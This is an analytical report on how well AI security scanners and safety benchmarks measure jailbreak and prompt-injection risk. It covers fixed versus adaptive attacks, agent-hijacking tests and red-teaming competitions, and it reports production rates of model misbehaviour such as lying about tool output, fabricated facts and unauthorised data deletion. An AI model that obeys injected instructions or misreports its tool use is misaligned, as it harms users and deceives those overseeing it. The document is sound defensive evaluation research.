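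Both rule-based and LLM-based detectors made basic mistakes. One of garak's string searches missed a successful attack because the model had written "ANTI-DAN" without the colon the detector expected. PyRIT's judging model identified harmful advice on hiding one's tracks online in one answer, but passed the answer because it also contained a refusal. On average, the LLM-based detectors in PyRIT and Giskard were still more reliable than the rule-based ones.

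The scanners also ranked the models' safety differently. Jailbreaks succeeded against Command R, one of the four models compared, 73% of the time with garak, 57% with Giskard, 51% with CyberSecEval and 8% with PyRIT. Command R was the least resistant of the four to jailbreaks in garak's results and the second most resistant in PyRIT's. Some of the difference arose because the scanners used different prompts, and all four tools have changed since the comparison.

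### Garak's measurements of its own detectors

Garak's developers now test many of its detectors against answers labelled by a mix of people and LLMs. Garak's documentation defines three measures. Precision is the share of flagged answers that are real hits. Recall, when it describes a detector and not a whole scanner, is the share of real hits that the detector flags. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

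F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

The developers sort detectors into five tiers by F1, from "critical" at 0.2 or below to "excellent" above 0.8. Even an "excellent" detector can give false assurance, because one that never raises a false alarm but misses 30% of successful attacks has an F1 of 0.82. Recall is a better measure of whether a clean result is trustworthy.

Garak's scan reports include a confidence interval for each success rate when there are at least 30 results. The interval accounts for the detector's error rates if they are available, but the developers have not evaluated every detector. Without those rates, the calculation assumes a perfect detector, so an interval may be narrow only because nobody has measured the detector's mistakes.

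### When two success rates are comparable

In *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues give two conditions that together make it meaningful to compare attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that make sense to compare (conceptual coherence), and each rate must measure its quantity accurately (measurement validity). Comparing three-year survival under one medical treatment with two-year survival under another fails the first condition, no matter how many patients take part.

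Some published comparisons of jailbreaks give one method more tries than another. In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 31% for GCG, an attack that adds a computer-optimised string to a request, and 89% for their own method, which varies the model's sampling settings. They scored one answer per request for GCG, but for their own method they generated 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and scored the most promising one. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 98%.

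Chouldechova and colleagues reran part of the experiment on two older Llama 2 models, with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers to each request under every setting. The success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under most settings. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to a small chance, which is often enough to produce a success in 49 tries.

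The number of tries can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose system A always gives a harmful answer to 20% of requests and never to the rest, while system B has a 10% chance of giving one on each try, whatever the request. With one try per request, A fails twice as often as B. With ten tries, A still fails on 20% of requests, but B fails on 65%.

Even when two rates count the same thing, unsuitable prompts can make them invalid. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found one that asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged one to be a request that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if answered, seven to be borderline and two to be clearly allowed. A model that answers an allowed request gets a worse safety score.

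The judge's mistakes can also make equally safe systems look different. If α is the true success rate,

expected reported rate = (share of real successes caught × α) + (share of failed attacks wrongly flagged × (1 − α)).

Suppose attacks succeed half the time against each of two systems, and the judge labels 80% of each system's answers correctly. For one system, the judge catches 76% of successful attacks and wrongly flags 16% of failed ones, so the reported success rate is 46%. For the other, it catches 90% and wrongly flags 30%, so the reported rate is 60%. Equal overall accuracy therefore doesn't make the reported rates comparable, and Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

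In one reported case, changing the judge reversed the ranking of two models. With a rule-based judge, a jailbreak had a success rate of 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With an LLM judge, the rates were 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet.

False alarms matter most when successful attacks are rare, as they should be in a system that is ready for release. If 1% of attacks succeed, and a detector catches 90% of the successes but wrongly flags 2% of the failures, the reported success rate will be 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of the flagged attacks will be false alarms. Differences between the scores of well-defended systems may then come mostly from how often the detector wrongly flags failed attacks.

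### Whether different tests agree

Tests also disagree when they give only a yes-or-no verdict on the same item. *After the Party* (2026) examined three security scanners that check add-ons for OpenClaw, an AI agent. These scanners inspect software rather than send prompts to a model, but users rely on their verdicts in a similar way. The scanners disagreed on 23,702 (38%) of the 61,990 add-ons that all three had checked. An audit estimated that about 24% of the add-ons with no flag from any scanner should have had one.

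Safety benchmarks are closer to AI vulnerability scanners, since they combine a set of prompts with a scorer, which works like a detector. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, separated these two parts in five popular benchmarks and ran all 25 combinations of prompt set and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers graded the same answer. The benchmarks all base their harm categories on the usage policies of major AI providers, so one might expect them to agree.

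The five scorers applied very different standards. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer labelled 97% of answers unsafe, while the other four labelled about 45%, 35%, 29% and 12% of the same answers unsafe. Changing the scorer generally shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 points across scorers and 9.9 points across prompts. The scorer had the larger effect for 8 of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample is small.

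The JailbreakBench scorer, which labels an answer unsafe only if it contains specific harmful details, gave the most stable results across prompt sets. Its strict rule may explain this, although a scorer that rarely flags answers also has less room to vary.

Rankings were stable at the top and bottom of the table but mostly unstable in the middle. Gemma-2 was among the three safest models in every combination ranked, and two models with deliberately disabled refusals were always among the four least safe. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places. A buyer could use tests like these to reject a model that has lost its safety training, but one benchmark is not enough to choose between two mid-ranked models. The rankings would probably agree less on a typical buyer's shortlist, which would not include models with disabled refusals.

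Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. For fraud, the average rank correlation was 0.84, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.39 for hate, harassment and violence, 0.37 for political campaigning and 0.29 for privacy. Within a single benchmark, privacy rankings had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's place in a privacy ranking therefore depended more on the choice of benchmark than on anything specific to privacy. The researchers matched categories by name, so some of the disagreement may come from prompts about different things.

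### Consistent tests that disagree

Benchmarks for AI agents, which carry out tasks with software tools, agree even less. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared three such benchmarks on the same 18 models. R-Judge tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of agents' actions. InjecAgent tests whether an agent follows malicious instructions hidden in the data it reads. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes.

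The median correlation between benchmarks was 0.22, apparently including two tests of general knowledge. Among the safety benchmarks, the correlation was 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent, 0.02 between R-Judge and AgentHarm, and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm, the second least safe on InjecAgent, and the worst at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so an incompetent model can score well.

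Random error from the choice of test items does not explain these disagreements. Wang and colleagues repeatedly split each benchmark's items in half and compared the models' scores on the two halves. After an adjustment for test length, each of the three benchmarks had a consistency of at least 0.96. If these figures are taken as reliabilities, any two benchmarks could correlate at up to about 0.96, but the correlations the researchers observed were far lower. Each benchmark therefore ranks models consistently, but they measure different things, so a buyer cannot substitute one ranking for another.

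A detector that makes the same mistake every time is perfectly consistent, so high consistency between halves does not show that the labels are correct. It also does not measure variation between runs, because Wang and colleagues ran each model only once per benchmark.

Scores on two tests of compliance with harmful requests, AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, did correlate, at 0.72 across 19 models after an adjustment for general knowledge. The 95% interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97, but the result suggests that one score can partly substitute for another when the tests target the same failure.

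A score can also depend on how testers treat answers they cannot grade. Only 116 of Llama-3.1-8B's 300 InjecAgent results were valid. The model resisted 32% of attacks among the valid results, 74% if all invalid results count as safe, and 12% if they all count as successful attacks. Garak leaves out answers it cannot score, so a comparison of its pass rates should include how many it left out.

A correlation found across a few systems can disappear when more are tested. When Wang and colleagues had tested only seven models, scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm had a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, it was 0.02. In a quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18, the correlation was at least 0.5 in either direction. A study that compared scan scores with incidents for only seven systems could find a spurious correlation in the same way.

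## Fixed probes compared with attackers who adapt

Even with perfect labels, a scan measures resistance only to the attacks in its suite. Several research teams have tested the same model or defence against known attacks and then against attackers who could revise their attacks. The adaptive attackers usually had much higher success rates, often by tens of percentage points. There is much weaker evidence that fixed probes rank systems incorrectly.

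Most of these experiments test indirect prompt injection, also called agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in the emails, web pages or files that an AI agent reads.

### The agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025 the US AI Safety Institute, now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published tests of agents powered by Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The institute used AgentDojo, a public benchmark that simulates office work, travel booking, banking and the messaging app Slack. Each test case pairs a legitimate task with a malicious one planted in the data, and the attack succeeds if the agent completes the malicious task. The upgraded model resisted the attacks already in use much better than its predecessor did.

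In CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, red-teamers from CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute wrote new attacks for this model, using a random subset of the office tasks to develop them and office tasks they had set aside to test them. The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time and the strongest new one 81%. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, although the team had not designed them for those. CAISI did not report how many tasks it set aside, so the margin of error is unknown, but chance would explain a 70-point gap only if there were very few.

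CAISI also found that making 25 attempts at each of five malicious tasks raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. These averages combine tasks that differ greatly in harm. CAISI often got the agent to download and run a malicious script, but rarely got it to complete a long sequence of file theft and extortion.

CAISI reported no test of the older Sonnet against the new attacks. The upgrade may therefore have been the safer of the two versions, as the results from the existing attacks indicated, even though those results greatly understated how easily an attacker could hijack it.

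### Published defences retested

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The developers of most defences had reported attack success rates near zero. For each defence, the researchers picked the automated attack method they thought most likely to break it, ran that method with a large amount of computing power, and checked the successful attacks by hand. Attack success rates exceeded 90% for most defences.

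Two defences that add reminders or markers to the agent's prompt let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. For Meta SecAlign, a model trained to ignore injected instructions, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter that screens text for injections, did somewhat better, letting through 71% of adaptive attacks.

The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human attackers. On a selected subset of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human attackers as a group broke every scenario.

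Some of the automated attackers had information that an outsider might lack, such as a filter's confidence scores, but full knowledge of the defence was not always necessary. Against one defence, MELON, automated search succeeded 76% of the time without information about how it worked and 95% with it.

An adaptive success rate also depends heavily on the attacker. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) reports that six adaptive attacks had average success rates of only 12.5% and 5% against two small models protected by Meta SecAlign's method. These figures are not directly comparable with those of Nasr and colleagues, who attacked a different model, but attackers described as "adaptive" clearly vary widely in strength. With the defence the paper introduces, fixed and adaptive attacks had almost equal success rates on one model (2.90%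 and 2.92%), though a stronger adaptive attacker might still succeed more often than the fixed attacks.

A weak adaptive test can produce a perfect score. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to write injections against two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra. With two existing training methods, the attacker never succeeded, so a tester using those methods would have reported a pass rate of 100%. After the researchers trained the attacker on a sequence of increasingly resistant targets, it succeeded within ten tries in 94% of test cases against Luna and 45% against Terra.

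*AutoPI* (2026) warns that an evaluation can overstate robustness if it omits a technique, however well it adapts the ones it includes. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) ran 30 published jailbreaks against ten models. Half of the attacks never worked on GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, but one worked 82% of the time, so a suite containing only the failed half would have given the model a perfect score.

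### Public attack competitions

From 8 March to 6 April 2025, the security company Gray Swan ran a public competition sponsored by the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. Almost 2,000 people attacked agents powered by 22 models in 44 simulated deployments. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports about 1.8 million attempts and more than 62,000 successes, or roughly one success in 29 attempts. Participants still found successful attacks on every model for every target behaviour.

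The organisers then turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a fixed benchmark and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. With one attack per behaviour, the models violated their policies on 20% to 60% of behaviours. With ten, most models failed on nearly all behaviours. A fixed benchmark can therefore be hard to pass if its attacks are recent and came from skilled people. To stop developers from training against the benchmark, the organisers planned to keep their leaderboard private and update it.

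*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a follow-up with 13 models and 464 participants. An attack counted as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid this from the user. Participants made about 272,000 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

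Successful attacks transferred mostly in one direction, from robust models to weaker ones. The researchers reran a sample of these attacks on other models. The 44 that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. None of the sampled attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A strong model could therefore pass every test in a suite built from attacks on weak models and still be vulnerable to attacks the suite doesn't include.

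The competition is now held regularly, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that such events are particularly useful for testing models that already resist known attacks.

### Rankings under fixed and adaptive attack

A buyer choosing between two products may care more about which is safer than about the exact success rate. Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't rank defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. Other studies allow a comparison.

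*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences on agents built on five models. It compared AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with an automated attacker that received only the success rate of each attempt and had six rounds to improve. The table gives both attacks' success rates for GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model, over 389 test cases.

| Defence | Approach | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
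|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL | Restricts actions | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| PIGuard | Filters data | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DRIFT | Restricts actions | 2.6% | 6.4% |
| ROPE | Restricts actions | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| ProtectAI | Filters data | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| Progent | Restricts actions | 8.2% | 7.7% |
| DataFilter | Filters data | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| Reminder | Adds a warning | 39.3% | 40.4% |
| Spotlighting | Marks untrusted text | 51.7% | 46.8% |
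| PromptGuard | Filters data | 54.2% | 49.4% |

The defences ranked similarly under the fixed and adaptive attacks, with a rank correlation of 0.83, and the same three were weakest under both. The serious exception was PIGuard, which tied for first place under the fixed attack but came sixth under the adaptive one. A buyer using only the fixed results would have had no reason to prefer CaMeL to PIGuard on security. However, even with no attack under way, agents using CaMeL completed only 26% of their tasks, compared with 67% for agents with no defence.

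Without defences, the five models ranked in the same order under the fixed and adaptive attacks. Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most resistant, with attack success rates of 0.3% and 1.8%, and GPT-4o-mini was the least, with 59% and 52%. Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues did not let their attacker reuse existing attacks, whereas a real attacker could use whichever kind worked better.

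In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) tested two recent Anthropic models and found that both fixed and adaptive attacks succeeded less often on Claude Fable 5 than on Claude Opus 4.8. The study used 7,826 harmful requests and counted a success only if at least four of five judging models agreed. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.04% on Fable 5. The strongest adaptive attack succeeded on 8.5% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5.

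Those percentages use different units, since each request went through six fixed disguises but only one adaptive search, which could try several prompts. The fixed disguises succeeded on at most 1.0% of requests for Opus 4.8 and 0.2% for Fable 5, assuming every success involved a different request. The adaptive attack therefore succeeded on at least eight times as many requests for Opus 4.8 and at least 23 times as many for Fable 5. Because these multipliers differ so much, a tester cannot estimate the adaptive rate by scaling up the fixed one.

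In the follow-up competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the models ranked broadly the same when 2,679 successful attacks were replayed as a fixed test. Opus 4.5 was still the most robust, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the live competition, did better on the replay than Qwen3 VL and one of Amazon's models. The live and replay rankings were more likely to agree because the replayed attacks came from the same competition and included ones that had already succeeded against each model.

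Fixed tests are least useful for ranking systems when nearly all of them pass. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026) reports that leading models have saturated the fixed prompt-injection benchmarks since autumn 2025. Yin and colleagues ran a standard fixed attack on six models in 560 test cases, and five resisted it every time. They then took an attacker trained against GPT-5.6-Terra and used it on new targets without further training. Within ten tries, it succeeded in 22% of cases against Gemini 3.6 Flash and 95% against DeepSeek V4 Flash.

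The sixth model, a version of Qwen trained to resist injections, failed 3.6% of the fixed cases and would have come last in a ranking based on them. It failed 87% of cases against the trained attacker, and DeepSeek V4 Flash did worse.

### The attacker's cost

Some testers estimate the cost of a successful attack instead of counting failed attempts. If one in 1,000 candidate attacks works and each try costs 10 cents, the pass rate is 99.9%, but an attacker can expect to find a working attack for about $100.

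The research nonprofit FAR.AI used this kind of measure for a leaderboard it launched in July 2026. Its staff broke known jailbreaks into components, which an automated toolkit recombined into a very large number of attacks. They ran several hundred thousand prompts against four models and estimated the cost of finding a "universal jailbreak", an attack that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain such as biology or cyberattacks.

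FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) puts the cost of finding a universal jailbreak for xAI's Grok 4.5 at $58 across all the domains tested, or $24 for cyberattacks alone. The cost for Gemini 3.1 Pro was less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and estimates that finding one with its toolkit would cost more than $14,000.

A cost estimate can distinguish between systems that would all have high pass rates, and a security team can compare it with what an attacker might gain. But the estimate depends on the attacker's tools and on what counts as success. FAR.AI's headline figures assume a low-effort attacker, and it reports that an expert who learned from earlier results increased the number of universal jailbreaks about tenfold for some models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5, but Franco's automated attacks,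 which covered a much broader range of requests, got 620 harmful answers from it.

### How often determined attackers appear

None of these experiments measured how many people attack deployed systems or how hard they try. Dziemian and colleagues describe their success rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as real-world attack frequencies. Their participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action to trigger, while a real attacker would often have to guess. The organisers also asked vendors to switch off extra filters that would normally protect their systems.

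The mix of attackers determines how much the gap between fixed and adaptive results matters. Suppose a system receives 10,000 copied attacks a month, of which 0.1% succeed, and ten determined attackers also target it, half of them successfully. The copied attacks cause ten incidents and the determined attackers cause five. With 100 determined attackers, that group would cause 50 incidents, and a scan made up of copied attacks would miss the source of most incidents. Nasr and colleagues' attackers got past every filter they tested, but the paper accepts that filters have some practical value because they block unsophisticated attacks.

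### The case for fixed probes

Fixed probes are much cheaper than skilled attackers. The two Gray Swan competitions offered prizes of $171,800 and $40,000. Few companies could spend that much on every update, but a developer can rerun a scan automatically after each one. Ma and colleagues also point out that attacks developed with human help are hard to reproduce. If a system does worse in this year's competition than in last year's, the participants may simply have improved.

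Franco's study shows why repeatability matters. When Franco tested one-shot persuasive rewrites of the same 7,826 requests, the success rate rose from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. A company that assumed the newer version was at least as safe would have missed the increase. But Franco had switched to a newer model for writing the attacks between the two rounds, so part of the increase may come from a better attacker. Sending both versions the same prompts would have ruled this out.

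Franco did not run the fixed disguises on Fable 5.1, so nobody knows whether they would have revealed the new weakness to persuasion. A failed probe is easier to interpret than a pass, because anyone who finds the same prompt can try it on the deployed system.

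## Forecasts checked against production traffic

The experiments so far compare one test with another. Checking a prediction requires making a forecast before a system's release and counting its failures afterwards. The closest published example is OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), which forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT and compared the forecasts with real conversations. It also tested whether a fixed set of difficult prompts, the nearest thing in the study to a static probe suite, predicted changes in those rates.

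### Replaying real conversations

The researchers call their method deployment simulation. It replays old conversations with a new model:

1. Draw a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a message from the user.
2. Have the unreleased model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour and add any to the list of behaviours to track.
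4. Fix the detector's instructions and count how many replies show each behaviour. This rate is the forecast.
5. After the release, run the same detector on real conversations with the new model and compare the two rates.

The study covers about 1.3 million conversations with GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers tracked 20 behaviours. Eleven are types of disallowed content, such as hate and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine involve misleading the user, for example by inventing the output of a tool. The researchers used another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, to detect the behaviours.

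The researchers committed to forecasts without knowing the outcome only for GPT-5.4. Their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 are retrospective. They registered the first GPT-5.4 forecasts on 6 March 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered revised ones on 20 April. The model was already in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the results until the next day.

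OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all its forecasts. If the true rate of a behaviour were 10 in 100,000 replies, a typical forecast would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

### How the fixed prompts did

OpenAI's fixed set, "Challenging Prompts", consists of prompts from real conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved, and OpenAI uses the results in its launch decisions. OpenAI warns in the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), its safety report for a later model, that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic. Those error rates could still show whether a new model will be better or worse than the last one.

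Williams and colleagues tested this on nine categories of disallowed content across three model changes, for 27 comparisons in total. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The fixed prompts predicted the right direction in 7 of those 13 cases (54%), and replay did so in 12 (92%).

With only 13 cases, the approximate 95% intervals are wide, ranging from 29% to 77% for the fixed prompts and from 67% to 99% for replay. The fixed prompts could therefore be worse than a coin toss at predicting large changes, or right about three times in four. The intervals are also calculated as if the cases were independent, although several are the same category at successive releases.

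Replay was right in five cases where the fixed prompts were wrong, and the reverse never happened. If the methods were equally good, all five would favour replay only about 3% of the time. But three of the five cases concern extremism, where the fixed prompts produced no failures for any model, and the researchers counted these ties as wrong answers. Without the ties, the fixed prompts were right in 7 of 10 cases and replay in 9 of 10. The data suggest that replay is better at predicting large changes, but they cannot show how much better it is.

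The table compares failures on the fixed prompts with failures in real conversations, using figures from Williams and colleagues.

| Category and measure | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremism, fixed prompts | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Extremism, per 100,000 real replies | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.8 | 4.6 |
| Help with violent crime, fixed prompts | 1.8% | 4.1% | 2.1% | 2.9% |
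| Help with violent crime, per 100,000 real replies | 35.2 | 19.7 | 24.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate, fixed prompts | 11.7% | 15.9% | 2.1% | 5.7% |
| Hate, per 100,000 real replies | 11.4 | 38.0 | 17.8 | 39.0 |

For extremism, the pass rate stayed at 100% while failures in production rose from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These rates are based on few flagged replies, so the exact size of the rise is uncertain. For help with violent crime, the failure rate on the fixed prompts moved in the opposite direction from the production rate at every release. For hate, it moved in the same direction every time but was a poor guide to the level. GPT-5.4 failed on half as many hate prompts as GPT-5 but produced hateful content more than three times as often in production.

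OpenAI's choice of prompts may explain some of this. It included each prompt because an earlier model failed on it, so the set reflects old weaknesses. A new model can lack those weaknesses but fail on other requests. It can also fail on the old prompts with little effect in deployment, because few users send anything like them.

Replay's advantage disappeared when the real rate changed by less than a factor of 1.5. In those 14 cases, the fixed prompts gave the right direction nine times and replay gave it eight times. Many of these changes are small enough to be noise, so no method could predict them reliably.

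Failure rates on the fixed prompts also gave some indication of which categories failed most often in real use. The rank correlation between a category's failure rate on the fixed prompts and its rate in real use, calculated from the published figures, ranged from 0.39 to 0.78 across the four models. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only nine categories.

### Turning a test score into a rate

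A failure rate on difficult prompts has to be converted before it can serve as a forecast of the real rate. For each category, Williams and colleagues fitted the line

log q = α log x + β,

where x is a model's failure rate on the fixed prompts and q is its rate in real conversations. They found α and β from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, then put in GPT-5.4's score to forecast its real rate. Three models are very few for fitting a line with two unknowns.

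Replay's forecasts were closer than the fixed prompts' in six of the nine categories. Relative to the real rates, the fixed prompts' largest errors were for extremism and help with non-violent crime. GPT-5.4 had no failures on the fixed prompts for either category, which gave forecasts of 0.1 and 0.7 per 100,000 replies, but the real rates were 4.6 and 11.4.

A one-sided test of replay's overall advantage gave a p-value of 0.047, so a gap at least this large would arise about 5% of the time if the two methods were equally good. The researchers first calculated 0.006, but after seeing the results they found an error that had made the fixed-prompt forecasts look worse than they were. They therefore advise against treating the corrected result as confirmation.

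### The assumption of no change

A much simpler forecast is that each behaviour will be as common in the new model as in the last one. Williams and colleagues had predicted that replay would be more accurate than this forecast, and it was not. Replay was closer in 11 of the 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66). The forecasts registered before the release were also no more accurate than the simpler forecast (p = 0.64).

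The table gives rates per 100,000 replies for some of the behaviours tracked in GPT-5.4. The fixed prompts cover only disallowed content.

| Behaviour | No change from GPT-5.2 | Replay | Fixed prompts | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | – | 206.8 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | – | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | – | 35.2 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 53.9 | 110.2 |
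| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 47.6 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.8 | 25.1 | 18.6 | 39.0 |
| Help with violent crime | 24.9 | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |

Replay caught the threefold rise in lying about tools, which a forecast of no change missed. But its forecast for calculator hacking, in which a model does arithmetic with its web browser while acting as though it had searched for something, was too low by a factor of 21. The researchers accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the method.

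The scoring rule helps explain the overall result. If a forecast gives a behaviour the probability p, and K of N real replies show it, the penalty is

−[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N.

The penalty is large when the forecast gave the real count a very low probability, and the largest penalties come from large misses on common behaviours. Replay's gain on lying about tools almost exactly offset its loss on fabricated facts. Calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit, and without it replay would have scored only slightly behind the other method.

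Replay predicted the real rate better than an assumption of no change in 8 of the 11 categories where that rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the other 9. Changes that large matter most to a developer, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change that much. A developer who relied on replay would therefore also have accepted its errors in the other nine categories.

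Across all three forecast releases, replay's forecasts had a correlation of 0.91 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale. The correlation is high mostly because some behaviours are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for a forecast of no change. A scanner vendor could report a similarly high correlation without being able to predict any change from one version to the next.

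Replay's forecasts of failure rates were also more often too low than too high. For GPT-5.4, the forecast was below the real rate in 12 of the 20 categories, above it in seven and equal to it, to one decimal place, in one.

### Where the errors came from

A replay forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product or because users start asking for different things. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations. Any difference between the replayed and original replies must come from the simulation or chance, since the users' messages are the same. They then compared GPT-5.4's replies to its own users with its replies to GPT-5.2's users to isolate the effect of changes in what people asked.

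The simulation caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect this was mainly because they generated replies with different software from what ChatGPT uses. They have since corrected the mismatch.

Tools are harder to simulate because web search results change from week to week and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could also cause the harm that the test is meant to prevent. For coding agents, the researchers had another model imitate the tools' responses, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool calls and read-only versions of online services. A separate model then judged which of two runs was real. It picked the simulated run 11.6% of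 the time when the imitating model had none of these aids and 49.5% when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

Changes in what users asked caused smaller errors, but these releases came within months of each other and had similar features. The researchers warn that the result may not hold if a new model can do something its predecessor could not, because old conversations contain no requests for it.

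Real rates also varied from week to week while the same model was in use, typically by more than they changed between one release and the next. OpenAI was updating ChatGPT's standing instructions during these periods, so the model was not the only thing that changed. A test run before release, such as a scan, gives a single score, which cannot match a rate that keeps changing.

The method also depends on having enough conversations. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so those would need targeted tests or extrapolation from near misses.

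Replay can, however, reveal misbehaviour that nobody had thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran their automated search on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found the behaviour, so the same search before the release would have warned them. This is a single success with a fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many rarer ones the search would miss.

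### Forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish replay forecasts, but checking them has proved difficult. OpenAI says in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) that it could not fairly compare its GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened because it had changed the simulation too much in the meantime. Garak's users face a similar problem when a new version changes the scores.

The GPT-5.6 card reports one partly successful forecast, for coding agents that OpenAI's staff used. Replay indicated that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data without permission, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI monitored the model's real use inside the company, it found increases of similar size.

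### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Only the company that holds recent conversations can replay them, so Williams and colleagues repeated the replay with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection that Schwarzer and Niekum also used. People had these conversations with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024, after agreeing to let them be published.

The forecasts were worse but still informative. They were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with OpenAI's recent conversations. Forecasts based on WildChat correctly identified which of two models would misbehave less 64% of the time. Those based on the fixed prompts were right in 16 of 27 comparisons (59%), but they covered fewer behaviours, so the two percentages do not show which method is better.

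Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 behaviours. The forecasts had a correlation of 0.65 with the real rates, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of them. As with the full method, much of this correlation may come from some behaviours being more common than others. A more demanding check is to rank the models on each behaviour separately. The average rank correlation with the real order was 0.57, so the WildChat data contained information about differences between models.

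WildChat worked much less well for the six behaviours linked to tools and long tasks. On the raw measure, errors for these behaviours were about 37 times as large as for the others. WildChat consists mostly of short chats without tools, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. An auditor could therefore use it to check a chatbot, but would learn little from it about an agent that handles email or edits code.

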